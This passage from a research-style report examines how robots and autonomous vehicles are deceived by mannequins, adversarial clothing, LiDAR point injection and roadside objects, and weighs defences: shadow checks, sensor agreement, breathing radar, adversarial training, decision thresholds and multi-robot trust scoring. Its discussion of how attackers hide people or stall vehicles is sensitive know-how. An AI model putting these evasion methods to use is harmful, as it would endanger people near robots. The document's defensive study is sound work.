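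*l* = *d* × *h* / (*H* − *h*).

If the LiDAR is 2 m above the ground, a person 10 m away who is crouching at a height of 1 m casts a shadow 10 m long. If the person stands up to a height of 1.7 m, the shadow lengthens to about 57 m. An object as tall as the sensor casts an endless shadow, so the software has to set a maximum length.

*Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) looked for shadows behind 607 objects in 120 street scenes from the KITTI dataset. It found shadows for 98.3 per cent of the objects, and for 41 of the 45 pedestrians. It could not assign a shadow when, for example, a person stood right in front of a vehicle.

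Their system checks objects that a detector has already reported. It traces lines from the LiDAR past the edges of each object to outline the shadow behind it, then looks for points in that shadow up to 20 cm above the ground. Points near the middle of the shadow or just behind the object count more than points at the shadow's edges, where small errors in the object's box could let in stray points. Too many points in the shadow, after this weighting, suggest that the laser pulses passed through the supposed object.

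To test this, Hau and colleagues inserted false cars, pedestrians and cyclists into 600 scenes, 5 to 8 m from the sensor. Each had at most 200 points, the most that researchers had then managed to inject with a laser. The system flagged 94 per cent of the false objects and 6.9 per cent of the real ones. If only one object in 1,000 were false, about 99 per cent of the objects it flagged would be real. A second stage, which separates false objects from real ones with disturbed shadows, can correct some of these errors.

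An attacker who knows about the check could add points to a real person's shadow so the robot dismisses the person as fake. Hau and colleagues calculated that this would take at least 200 injected points. They set the system's range at 10 m because the ground returns fewer points further away, which makes a convincing shadow easier to fake. A 2 m square patch of ground returned an average of 859 points at 5 to 10 m, but only 103 at 20 to 25 m.

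All of this concerns false objects made with a laser. The check would accept a mannequin, a plywood tank or a cardboard cut-out, because each is solid and has a normal shadow.

### Finding a hidden person by their shadow

Shadows are more useful against concealment. A person the detector misses still blocks laser pulses, and so casts a shadow, even when holding an umbrella or a guitar case. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau, Demetriou and Lupu (2022) therefore start with the shadows and look for the objects that cast them. The hidden object's shadow is still visible in the scans they show from four published attacks, including the rooftop cargo and the misshapen objects described earlier.

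Their method searches an area 10 m wide and 30 m long in front of the vehicle. It divides a thin layer near the ground into cells 30 cm across and groups the empty ones into possible shadows. It then traces lines from these cells back to the LiDAR and collects the points along them. Points inside the box of a known object are already accounted for, so the software groups only the rest into clusters. It draws a box around each cluster and reports it as an unidentified obstacle.

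The researchers ran the method on 7,480 KITTI scenes, with these results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Labelled objects in the search area | 10,426 |
| Objects matched to a shadow | 10,259 (98.4%) |
| False positive rate | 11.9% |
| Average overlap between the reported and true boxes | 33.2% |
| Average error in distance to the object's near edge | 1.8 m |
| Average processing time per scene | 36.5 s |

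The objects the detector missed were near the edge of the search area, and their shadows fell outside it. Most of the false positives were real but unlabeled objects, such as road dividers and traffic lights, which a vehicle should avoid anyway.

The 98.4 per cent figure measures how well the method finds ordinary objects without help from a detector, not how well it works against an attacker. Hau and colleagues imitated concealment by deleting an object's label rather than hiding the object, on the assumption that a real attack would leave the shadow unchanged.

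This version is too inaccurate and too slow to protect people near a moving robot. Its average error of 1.8 m is larger than the 1.48 m separation distance in the factory example. It takes 36.5 seconds to process a scan, and in that time a robot moving at 1 m/s would cross the whole search area. Hau and colleagues suggest using the method to analyse recordings until they can make it faster.

The method also cannot identify what it finds, so it reports a hidden person only as an obstacle of unknown type. The open-source driving system Autoware can get a similar result by grouping neighbouring points, without looking for shadows. Hau and colleagues argue that shadows provide separate evidence, but they did not measure whether checking for shadows reveals anything that simple grouping misses.

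They left for future work the case of an attacker who also uses a laser to fill in the shadow. A person without a laser might achieve a similar effect by standing against a hedge or a parked van, because the software could then merge the person's points with those of the larger object.

### Agreement between sensors

The more measurements a robot takes, the more an attacker has to keep consistent. LaValle and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that works out its position from the strength of radio signals from fixed towers. With one tower, an attacker who changes the signal's strength makes the robot calculate that it is nearer or further away than it is, and no other measurement contradicts this. With two towers, some changes still give a plausible position. With three, each signal places the robot on a circle around its tower, and changing one signal even slightly means that the three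 circles no longer meet at a point.

This precision depends on perfect measurements. Measurements from real sensors always differ slightly, so a robot has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can stay within that tolerance. An attacker can also coordinate the signals. Medici, LaValle and Sakçak (2025), in *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents*, designed a controller that adjusts all three towers together as the robot moves. It is meant to bring the robot to the wrong place while every position estimate stays plausible and the robot calculates that it has reached its goal. The controller has to know the robot's true position, and the robot in their model has no defence against false signals.

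A robot can also fail to use data that contradict an illusion. LaValle and colleagues describe how researchers fooled a robot vacuum cleaner by moving a piece of cardboard around to trigger its contact sensor. The robot mapped a wall that wasn't there and reported that it had finished cleaning a room smaller than the real one, although its depth sensor had measured some of the walls beyond the false one.

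The most useful check is usually to compare visible-light and thermal images when a figure may be a mannequin, and camera and LiDAR data when a person is wearing patterned clothing. An attacker can respond with a heated mannequin, or with a single object that misleads both sensors. Agreement between sensors is weak evidence if their errors have the same cause, as in the earlier calculation of correlated errors.

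LaValle and colleagues argue that sensors inside the robot are the hardest to deceive from outside. Wheel and joint sensors record how far the robot has moved, so it can predict how its view of a real object should change. Misleading a wheel sensor would take something like lifting the robot so that its wheels turn in the air.

### Watching for longer

An illusion that works in a single image may fail over several seconds. Suppose patterned clothing hides its wearer in 71 per cent of frames, the average in the visible-thermal test. In 30 independent frames, the robot would detect the person about nine times. A tracker that needs several detections in a row might discard all nine as noise. But if the detector reports a person at an empty spot in only 2 per cent of frames, 30 frames would produce fewer than one false detection there on average. Nine intermittent detections in the same place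 are therefore good evidence that someone is there.

An attacker could respond by optimising clothing over whole videos of people walking, as Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) did in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*. They designed prints for shirts, trousers and hats to keep the detector's score low throughout each video. They report that the printed clothes reliably hid the wearer in indoor and outdoor recordings. A robot facing such clothes gets fewer chance detections to combine.

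A robot can also detect an illusion when a later observation contradicts an earlier one. In an example from LaValle and colleagues, one robot blocks a doorway while another maps the room, so the second robot maps the doorway as part of a solid wall. The deception lasts until the first robot leaves and the second returns to find an opening where its map shows a wall.

A mannequin has no trouble staying put, so watching it for longer through the same camera reveals no contradiction.

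### Moving to a new viewpoint

A robot can look for a contradiction by changing its position, which is called active viewing. This works well against flat pictures and can also help against clothing. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* reports tests of one patterned outfit on a detector with nine defences. The outfit fooled the detector in more than 80 per cent of images taken from 4 m in front of the wearer, whichever defence was used. Most defences worked best from the side, probably because less of the pattern was visible.

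The best viewing distance depended on the defence. Averaged over all angles, the outfit became less effective with distance against most defences, although it still hid the wearer in more than 20 per cent of images at every distance tested. Two defences that look for unusually busy areas of the image worked better close up. A robot that does not know which pattern it faces might therefore learn more from viewing the person at several distances than from driving towards them.

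A robot needs time to reach a side view. From 10 m in front of a person, the shortest route to a point 4 m to their side is about 11 m, which takes about 11 seconds at 1 m/s. The wearer can keep turning to face the robot as it moves. A second robot already at the side could provide the view immediately.

Designers of adversarial clothing already optimise the print for many viewing angles. Wang and colleagues sewed a wearable version of their tiled camouflage and tested it at various distances and angles and against various backgrounds. A mannequin needs no such preparation, because it has a human shape from every side. A robot that moves closer may pick up the mannequin's painted eyes or arm joints, but only if its software is designed to detect them.

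None of these researchers had a robot choose its own viewpoint to expose a deception. The case for active viewing comes from geometry and from tests that varied the camera's position, so it is unclear how many deceptions a robot would catch this way or how long it would need.

### Movement and gait

A figure that takes a step or raises its head is probably not an ordinary mannequin. Cameras and radar can both detect such movements. *Searching for Survivors through Random Human-Body Movement Outdoors by Continuous-Wave Radar Array* uses a 24 GHz radar to find living people by their movements, which change the phase of the reflected wave.

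An attacker can respond to a gait check with a dummy whose legs move, like those in car safety tests. A cheaper option might be a mannequin in a loose coat on a windy day, since moving cloth also reflects radio waves. A test of gait as a defence would have to include such dummies as well as real people who are standing, sitting and lying still. Few such tests seem to have been published.

### Heat

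An unheated mannequin normally lacks a person's warm face and hands. *A Survey of Computer Vision Methods for 2D Object Detection* describes a rescue helicopter that uses this difference. Its software searches a thermal image for areas at a plausible human body temperature, discards those without a human shape and runs a detector on the rest.

This order saves computing time, but a person has to pass every step. The software discards a casualty under a foil blanket at the first step, and one who is half buried may fail the second. It could also accept a mannequin that the sun has warmed to about 33 °C. *Searching for Survivors* adds that a thermal camera can show from body temperature whether someone is alive only after a significant delay.

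### Breathing

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *A Method for Remotely Sensing Vital Signs of Human Subjects Outdoors*, note that cameras on drones and vehicles can find bodies but have difficulty showing whether they are alive. Their portable 24 GHz radar looks for breathing instead. When the chest moves by a distance *x*, the phase of the reflected wave changes by

*φ* = 4π*x*/*λ*,

where *λ* is the wavelength, 12.5 mm at 24 GHz. If the chest rises by 5 mm, the phase shifts by about 288 degrees, which is easy to measure in good conditions. But if the robot itself moves by 1 mm, the phase shifts by 58 degrees, so the robot has to stand very still or correct for its own movement. Other things that move near the person also interfere, and Li, Chen and colleagues developed ways to filter them out.

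Checking for breathing with radar takes time because breathing is slow. At 15 breaths a minute, three breaths take 12 seconds. At 6 breaths a minute, as might happen with a badly injured person, they take 30 seconds. Distance also makes the check harder, because the strength of a radar echo from a small target falls with the fourth power of distance. An echo from 8 m away is a sixteenth as strong as one from 4 m.

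Radar does have advantages over cameras. Smoke, fog and obstacles can defeat optical and thermal sensors, according to *Advancing Remote Life Sensing for Search and Rescue*, which presents a drone-mounted radar for finding survivors. *Non-Contact Vital Signs Detection with UAV-Borne Radars* (Rong, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2020) describes drone radars that measure breathing and heart rate through clothing and building materials. In *Emergency Response Person Localization and Vital Sign Estimation*, Schroth, Eckrich and colleagues (2023) put a commercial through-wall radar on a rescue robot. Their software locates several people and estimates how fast each is breathing, with promising results on data they collected in a difficult emergency setting.

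*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes in more detail what goes wrong. Its robots assessed casualties in a competition, and the team compared the robots' readings with those from belts around volunteers' chests. One radar measured breathing well when it had a clear view of the front of the chest, but the signal from the side was too weak. To measure heart rate, the ground robot asked people over a loudspeaker to keep still, which a confused person might not do. In the competition's second year, the team measured breathing with a thermal camera and used radar only when the camera produced no result.

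The team also tried a neural network that estimates breathing rate from video. It seemed to perform well, but its predictions were consistently in the average range for people. If the network has learned to output a typical rate, it might also do so for a mannequin, and a reading of 15 breaths a minute would then be weak evidence that anyone was breathing.

Comparing a breathing sensor with a chest belt shows how accurately the sensor measures someone who is known to be breathing, but not how often it would detect breathing in a dummy. To find out how reliably a breathing check rejects decoys, researchers would have to put clothed mannequins among the volunteers, with wind and moving equipment nearby, and count the false readings. An attacker could also use a dummy with a moving chest, like those hospitals use for training.

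### Detectors trained on deceptive examples

Developers can also make the detector itself harder to fool. In adversarial training, the training data includes correctly labelled examples designed to cause errors. Other defences try to remove suspicious patterns from the image or weaken their effect inside the detector.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes* tested nine such defences on real clothing in 2025. The researchers printed shirts and trousers, filmed two volunteers turning on the spot and ran the detector Faster R-CNN on the images. One outfit targeted the detector without a defence, and another targeted an adversarially trained version. A third targeted both of these at once, along with a version that limits strong signals inside the network. The table shows the percentage of images in which each outfit hid its wearer from the undefended detector and from five of the nine defended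 ones.

| Defence | Outfit for undefended detector | Outfit for trained detector | Outfit for three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial training | 5.5 | 76.6 | 64.8 |
| Limiting strong internal signals | 95.3 | 46.9 | 98.4 |
| Smoothing sharp contrasts | 28.1 | 78.9 | 82.8 |
| Repainting busy areas | 78.9 | 83.6 | 87.5 |
| Cutting out suspected patches | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |

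Adversarial training cut the success rate of clothes designed without knowledge of it from 96 to 5 per cent. When the attacker took the defence into account, the rate rose to 77 per cent. The attacker did not always need to know the exact defence, since the third outfit also beat the seven defences that the researchers had left out of its optimisation, with success rates between 69.5 and 96.1 per cent.

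Most of these defences came from work on small patches, and clothing is much larger. In a simulated test with a patch of the original size, limiting strong signals inside the detector raised its average precision from 0.37 to at least 0.53. A patch with sides 1.5 times as long, optimised against the defence, eliminated that benefit.

The adversarially trained detector had learned from faint changes to individual pixels, not from patterned clothes, so training on such clothes might help more. When Tu and colleagues retrained a LiDAR detector with random shapes on car roofs, even newly optimised cargo became much less effective at fooling it in simulation. But Hau, Demetriou and Lupu report that adversarial training did not effectively reduce the success of Cao, Wang and colleagues' attack, which targets both sensors in systems that combine cameras and LiDAR.

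Some defences can also make it harder to detect harmless people, such as someone in a brightly patterned shirt. In simulation, the undefended Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 0.89 for people in randomly patterned clothes. The defence that cuts out suspected patches lowered this to 0.48, while adversarial training raised it to 0.94.

### Guarantees and their limits

A certified defence has a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result. One such defence against patches analyses many copies of an image, each with a different part covered. If the covers are large and numerous enough, at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it. If the detector can still find the person in that copy, the patch cannot hide them. The proof holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

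Clothing breaks the second condition. In the camera example from the first section, a person 20 m away takes up less than 0.3 per cent of the image, so a fairly small cover could hide the entire outfit, but it would also hide most of the wearer and leave the detector little more than a face, hands and shoes to find. The guarantee protects a person holding a small printed card much better than one whose whole outfit is the patch.

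None of the nine defences in the 2025 clothing test was certified, so it provides no evidence about how certified defences perform on worn clothes. A guarantee for small patches does not imply one for garments.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and can guarantee performance against changes up to a certain size. It improved the attacked system's performance by an average of 61 per cent for small changes, but by only 15 per cent when the changes were four times as large. The tests used simulated control tasks rather than person detectors, but a patterned outfit is also a large change to the input.

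### Real people who fail the checks

A check for hidden people adds objects to the robot's map, so a mistake makes the robot slow down for a traffic light or a road divider. Mistakes are more dangerous in a check for dummies, because it removes objects from the map and can remove a real person.

People are most likely to fail a check for dummies if they cannot move, have become cold or are partly covered. The table shows how this could affect a robot that uses three checks. The percentages for each check are invented, and the last two rows assume that the checks fail independently.

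| Check | Worker on their feet | Motionless casualty | Mannequin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 95% pass | 10% | 5% |
| Warmth | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Breathing | 80% | 60% | 5% |
| Passes all three | 68% | 3% | 0.03% |
| Passes at least one | 99.9% | 82% | 19% |

A robot that requires all three signs of life rejects almost every mannequin, but also 97 per cent of casualties. If it requires only one sign, it recognises 82 per cent of casualties but mistakes about a fifth of the mannequins for people. Testing the system only on healthy volunteers who walk around would hide most of this problem.

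Tests therefore have to count both the decoys a check catches and the real people it rejects. Likewise, a full test of the warning about disguised birds would have to count the real birds that the model pursued.

Detecting breathing is also stronger evidence than failing to detect it. Suppose that one in ten motionless figures is a person, as in the casualty example in the previous section, and that the breathing check performs as in the table. If the robot detects breathing, the chance that the figure is a person rises from 10 to 57 per cent, whereas if it detects none, the chance falls only to about 4.5 per cent. Out of every 1,000 figures that the robot dismissed because it detected no breathing, about 45 would be people.

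## How should a robot and its team act when they cannot be sure?

A robot that cannot tell whether a figure is a person should choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Near people, this usually means slowing down or stopping on very weak evidence. By the same reasoning, a robot should have very strong evidence before it uses force.

### When to treat something as a person

Let *p* be the probability that an object ahead is a person, *a* the cost of a needless stop and *b* the cost of hitting someone. If the robot stops, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*, because the stop is needless only if the object isn't a person. If it drives on, its expected cost is *pb*. Stopping is better when (1 − *p*)*a* is less than *pb*, which rearranges to the same kind of threshold as the one for pursuing apparent birds:

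*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If *b* is a thousand times *a*, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The robot should therefore stop for a figure that is 99 per cent likely to be a mannequin. Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be best to act as if one class is true even when another is more probable.

The ratio of a thousand is only an illustration, and it is probably too low. If a needless stop wastes ten seconds, this ratio makes hitting a person only as bad as losing 10,000 seconds of work, which is less than three hours. The ratio should also change with the situation, because a collision does more harm at higher speed and a stop does more harm if the robot is blocking an ambulance.

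The rule needs a real probability, and a detector's confidence score may not be one. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful, developers can calculate the threshold directly from how bad each kind of mistake would be. A calibrated model's 10 per cent predictions come true 10 per cent of the time, but calibration is hard to check for predictions near 0.1 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 low-scoring objects are people, testers would have to examine about 3,000 of them without finding a person.

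Elkan also shows how to correct a probability when classes become more or less common. Suppose a detector gives a figure a 90 per cent chance of being a person, based on data in which half the figures were people. In a place where only one figure in 100 is a person, the corrected chance is about 8 per cent. The correction assumes that people and other objects each look as they did in the original data. An attacker can break that assumption by bringing in mannequins or wearing a patterned coat.

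The detector may give a concealed person a score close to zero, so the robot also has to apply the rule to obstacles the detector has not labelled. If more than one in 1,000 unlabelled obstacles in a warehouse is a person, the robot should treat them all as people.

### How dummies can stall a cautious robot

With such a low threshold, a robot can hardly ever dismiss a dummy. In the previous section's example, one motionless figure in ten was a casualty, and the robot checked for movement, warmth and breathing. If the robot detects none of these, the figure still has a 2.4 per cent chance of being a casualty, which is 24 times the threshold. A single mannequin in a narrow passage could therefore delay the robot until someone moved the mannequin. Under this rule, the robot could ignore such figures only if mannequins outnumbered motionless casualties by more than about 220 to 1.

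In *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Anderson and Shumailov call a large-scale version of this attack "stress jamming". The attacker fills an area with deceptive objects to force robots into their cautious, less useful modes.

Some planning software can stop a vehicle needlessly even when its sensors report the scene correctly. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched Apollo and Autoware for situations in which harmless objects keep a vehicle from driving as planned. They found nine flaws, seven of which could cause a permanent stop. In one, Apollo adds a 40 cm margin to every obstacle and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining gap is narrower than the car, which is 2.11 m wide. Objects just outside both edges of a lane reduce its usable width by 80 cm, so Apollo would treat an empty lane 2.9 m wide as blocked. In simulation, cardboard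 boxes or parked bicycles beside the road permanently stopped a vehicle.

People already exploit this caution in driverless taxis. In Denver, a man has trapped Waymo cars with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them more than 30 times (Police1, 2026). He first stops each car by pulling in front of it (Tangermann, 2026). Waymo put the total cost at roughly $2,000, and the district attorney's office did not press charges because it found no damage. During a 2023 protest in San Francisco, activists encouraged people to put cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis (Fortune, 2023). The cones are real, but they mislead the car about where it may drive.

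A printed stop sign is closer to a physical illusion. CarExpert describes videos in which Waymo cars stop for a man wearing a T-shirt printed with a stop sign. Some viewers suggested that the cars were stopping for a pedestrian in the road, so he repeated the test from the footpath. The cars stopped in three of four attempts. Four attempts is a small sample, and a car might stop for a person at the kerb anyway.

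People can stall a driverless car without deceiving it, simply by standing in front of it. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who held a car and its passenger in place this way. A dummy can also block a car, and nobody has to stay with it.

### Why force needs a different threshold

Now suppose an armed robot has to decide whether to fire. Let *q* be the probability that the target is a legitimate one, *b* the cost of shooting the wrong person and *a* the cost of holding fire against a real threat. Firing has the lower expected cost only if

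*q* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

With *b* again a thousand times *a*, the robot would have to be more than 99.9 per cent certain.

A robot might see a figure that has a 30 per cent chance of being an enemy soldier, a 30 per cent chance of being a teammate and a 40 per cent chance of being a mannequin. The robot should not drive into the figure, because it has a 60 per cent chance of being a person, and should not fire at it, because it has only a 30 per cent chance of being an enemy. If the robot used the same threshold for both decisions, a threshold of 0.1 per cent would make it fire, and one of 99.9 per cent would let it drive into the figure. When a probability falls between these thresholds, the robot should keep its distance and gather more evidence.

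The formula can give a bad threshold if the commander misjudges how serious each error is. If the commander counts both errors as equally serious, for example, the threshold for firing drops to 50 per cent. The laws of war also still apply, and they restrict whom a soldier may attack whatever the result of the calculation.

### Slowing down, looking again and asking for help

A robot can respond to uncertainty in several ways before it stops completely. The table estimates the delay from each response for a robot that moves at 1 m/s and detects a doubtful figure 10 m ahead. The operator's times are assumptions.

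| Response | Time | Human attention | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to 0.3 m/s for 10 m | 23 s | None | The robot still passes close by |
| Pass 3 m to one side | 1 s | None | Needs open space |
| Look from the side | 11 s | None | A mannequin has a human shape from every side |
| Call a robot from 20 m away | 20 s, plus a 40 s round trip for the other robot | None | Both robots may make the same mistake |
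| Ask an operator | 30 s, plus any queue | 30 s | The operator may see only video |
| Hand over control | 2 minutes or more | Full attention throughout | Too slow in an emergency |

Slowing down also reduces the space a robot needs. With the values from the factory example, the separation distance falls from 1.48 m at 1 m/s to about 0.75 m at 0.3 m/s. In an open yard the robot can easily keep its distance, but in a narrow aisle it may have to wait.

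Anderson and Shumailov argue that it is easier to detect an attack and switch to a cautious mode than to build a model that no attack can fool. One of their methods trains a neural network to avoid certain internal values and raises an alarm when an unusual input produces them. A patterned coat might trigger the alarm, but a mannequin might not, because its shape is familiar from the training data.

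Requests for human help can pile up. If each takes 30 seconds, one operator can answer 120 an hour. Suppose the robots normally send 60 an hour and decoys raise this to 180. The backlog grows by 60 requests an hour, so after an hour a new request waits 30 minutes.

Waymo had this problem by accident in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco. Its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in requests caused a backlog, and the delays added to congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called it an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts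 so they could proceed more decisively. A similar fix for decoys would reduce requests, but a robot that proceeds more decisively past apparent mannequins is also more likely to ignore a real person.

Stopped robots can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that operators may have to free robotaxis in a particular order, which is difficult if remote support handles each car separately. Stopped robotaxis also delay other road users, such as the driver in Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, who spent 50 minutes behind two stationary cars.

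Human help can even make things worse. Wan, Shen and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones and twice called a remote operator, whose help made the problem worse. A roadside team eventually had to come out, and the incident added more than ten minutes to the trip.

Handing over control works only if the robot is already in a safe state, so it has to brake before it asks an operator for help. Anderson and Shumailov note that safety drivers react too slowly even when they are inside the vehicle. If an operator needs five seconds to understand the scene, a car at 54 km/h travels 75 m in that time.

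### How robots can check each other's reports

A team can compare what its robots report about the same place. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, which gives every robot and every reported object a trust score between 0 and 1. Each robot sends a central computer its position, its detections and an estimate of the area it can see. The method assumes that this computer is trustworthy and that the robots' views overlap.

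The computer keeps two running totals for each object, *α* for supporting evidence and *β* for opposing evidence. The object's trust score is *α*/(*α* + *β*). Suppose both totals start at 1, two robots with trust scores of 0.8 each report the object, and a third with a score of 0.6 has a clear view of the spot but reports nothing. Then *α* rises to 2.6 and *β* to 1.6, giving the object a score of 0.62. The computer then updates the robots' own trust scores, raising the scores of those that reported trusted objects and lowering the scores of those that missed them. It can give negative evidence extra weight, so that a robot loses trust faster than it gains it.

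Hallyburton and Pajic tested this at simulated city junctions with four vehicles and roadside sensors. When an attacker made one vehicle report false objects, the method removed 94 per cent of the resulting error in the shared map. With two vehicles compromised, it removed 76 per cent on average. When a compromised vehicle left two real objects out of its reports, the others still reported them, so the shared map hardly changed.

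*Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, including Pajic, 2026) replaces the fixed rules with learned ones in a method called NeST-Bayes. The software builds a network that links robots and reported objects by agreements and contradictions. A neural network trained on 10,000 simulated scenarios uses these links to score each robot and object, and the scores add up over time. The method assumes that robots report their own positions honestly and that the software can usually match reports of the same object.

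The table compares the two methods in simulation. Precision is the share of robots or objects labeled trustworthy that actually are, and recall is the share of trustworthy ones that the method labels correctly. Cautious attackers mostly make false reports that other robots already seem to support.

| Situation | Method | Robots, precision / recall | Objects, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
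| Cautious attackers | MATE | 83.8% / 83.3% | 96.3% / 87.9% |
| Cautious attackers | NeST-Bayes | 86.5% / 92.5% | 97.0% / 94.4% |
| Aggressive attackers | MATE | 93.6% / 80.7% | 97.6% / 83.7% |
| Aggressive attackers | NeST-Bayes | 98.8% / 93.8% | 98.3% / 95.4% |
| 40–50% of robots dishonest | MATE | 58.9% / 59.0% | 81.5% / 67.4% |
| 40–50% of robots dishonest | NeST-Bayes | 89.1% / 85.9% | 93.3% / 86.5% |

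Neither method was good at identifying cautious attackers. Trusting every robot would have given a precision of 85.1 per cent, almost the same as that of NeST-Bayes. NeST-Bayes was much better at rejecting the false objects these attackers reported.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues also simulated a warehouse with five robots, two of them dishonest, where shelves often blocked the view. NeST-Bayes had an object precision of 97.3 per cent there but a recall of 85.0 per cent, so it failed to trust about 15 per cent of the real objects. These objects included walking workers, so a robot that deleted every distrusted object from its map could delete a person, which the 0.1 per cent rule would not allow. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend keeping distrusted objects in the central record and flagging them.

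### When every robot honestly sees the same decoy

Both methods look for robots that give false reports. If four honest robots all detect a mannequin, their reports agree and the mannequin's trust score goes up. If each robot has a trust score of 0.8, then after ten rounds of reports the mannequin's *α* reaches 33 while its *β* stays at 1, which gives it a trust score of 0.97.

Suppose a fifth robot has a thermal camera and correctly reports no person there. If its trust score is also 0.8, its ten reports raise *β* to 9 and lower the mannequin's score only to 0.79. The fifth robot would then lose trust for contradicting the majority. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that a false object is harder to identify when many robots detect it, unless some of the robots that don't detect it are already highly trusted.

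The methods assess whether an object exists and where it is, so a high score for a mannequin is not exactly wrong. The team goes wrong when it treats a trusted object as a confirmed person. To avoid this, the shared map could keep a separate probability for the object's class and record which kind of sensor supports it. Agreement between one camera and one thermal sensor would then count for more than agreement among four visible-light cameras running the same detector.

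These methods have more trouble detecting concealment. If a garment hides someone from every robot, there are no reports to compare. Both methods also need overlapping views, but robots often spread out during a search to cover more ground. Wang, Hsu and colleagues plan to have robots revisit uncertain detections or view them from other positions, which would help where only one robot has looked.

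### Can a person settle the question?

The philosopher David Danks argues in IEEE Spectrum that people should stay involved because attacks designed for machines typically don't affect humans. A person would not mistake the 3D-printed turtle described earlier for a rifle, or overlook someone in a garish adversarial shirt.

Mannequins and camouflage are different because people designed them to deceive other people. Soldiers used dummies long before detectors existed, and a thermal cloak can hide its wearer from a drone's pilot. Even the computed patterns of CephCam, the octopus-inspired system described earlier, made cars harder for volunteers to find. When one of these deceptions fools the robot, it is likely to fool the operator too.

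An operator may also have no better view than the robot. With the camera from the first section, a person 40 m away appears only 70 pixels tall, and video compression can remove more detail. Someone standing nearby could walk around a mannequin or touch it, but a remote operator has to rely on the robot's sensors. The operator's confirmation is more useful if they can move the robot closer or switch to another sensor.

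A robot that asks an operator to confirm its detections will ask about a mannequin but not about a person it has missed. To notice a concealed person, someone has to watch the full video, which takes far more attention than answering occasional questions. Danks accepts that people cannot review all the data that military surveillance systems collect, that they may have no time to examine the evidence, and that some sensors discard the original image.

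The figure that failed all three checks still had a 2.4 per cent chance of being a casualty. An operator's verdict of "dummy" would bring this below 0.1 per cent only if that verdict were about 25 times as likely for a mannequin as for a casualty. An operator who recognises 90 per cent of mannequins would therefore have to mistake fewer than 4 per cent of casualties for dummies. This would be hard for someone looking at a motionless figure on a screen.

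People also tend to defer to a robot's label, as the simulated drone missions showed. Asking operators for their own judgement before they see the label might make that judgement more independent. Human confirmation is a good defence against patterns that fool only machines, but a much weaker one against a convincing dummy.

### Identifying teammates directly

A team can avoid some of these problems by giving its members something that robots recognise, such as a radio tag, an infrared light or a printed marker. A radio tag does not depend on the wearer's appearance, so it can reveal a teammate who is lying still, has become cold or is wearing camouflage, any of which can defeat the checks in the previous section.

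A missing signal is much weaker evidence than a received one. Batteries run out, bodies and walls weaken radio waves, and mud can cover a marker. Suppose 2 per cent of teammates have a tag that isn't working and half the people in an area are teammates. Someone without a signal then has about a 2 per cent chance of being a teammate, 20 times the 0.1 per cent risk that the rule for force allows. The robot should therefore treat a signal as a reason to protect someone, but never treat a missing signal as a reason to fire or drive closer.

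Attackers can also imitate the signals. Anyone with a good photograph of a printed marker can copy it and put it on a mannequin. A radio tag can use a secret key to answer a fresh challenge each time, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. But an attacker who captures a working tag also has its key. This attacker resembles the insiders with valid credentials whom Hallyburton and Pajic designed their method to catch.

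An attacker without the key might relay the challenge to a real tag somewhere else and send back the tag's answer. The robot can detect this by timing the exchange. Radio waves travel about 30 cm in a billionth of a second, so a relay that adds 100 billionths of a second makes the tag appear 15 m further away. Timing does not expose a captured tag on a nearby dummy, because that tag is where it appears to be.

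In war, a beacon can also reveal its wearer to the enemy. A tag that transmits only when it receives a valid challenge reveals less than one that transmits constantly, but others may still detect its radio replies. Anyone with a suitable night-vision device can see an infrared light.

Tags also don't help people who don't have them, such as visitors, civilians and most casualties in a disaster. Anderson and Shumailov make this point about robotaxis, which cannot authenticate every driver, dog or cow they meet. A robot that works among strangers still has to treat an unidentified figure as a possible person.
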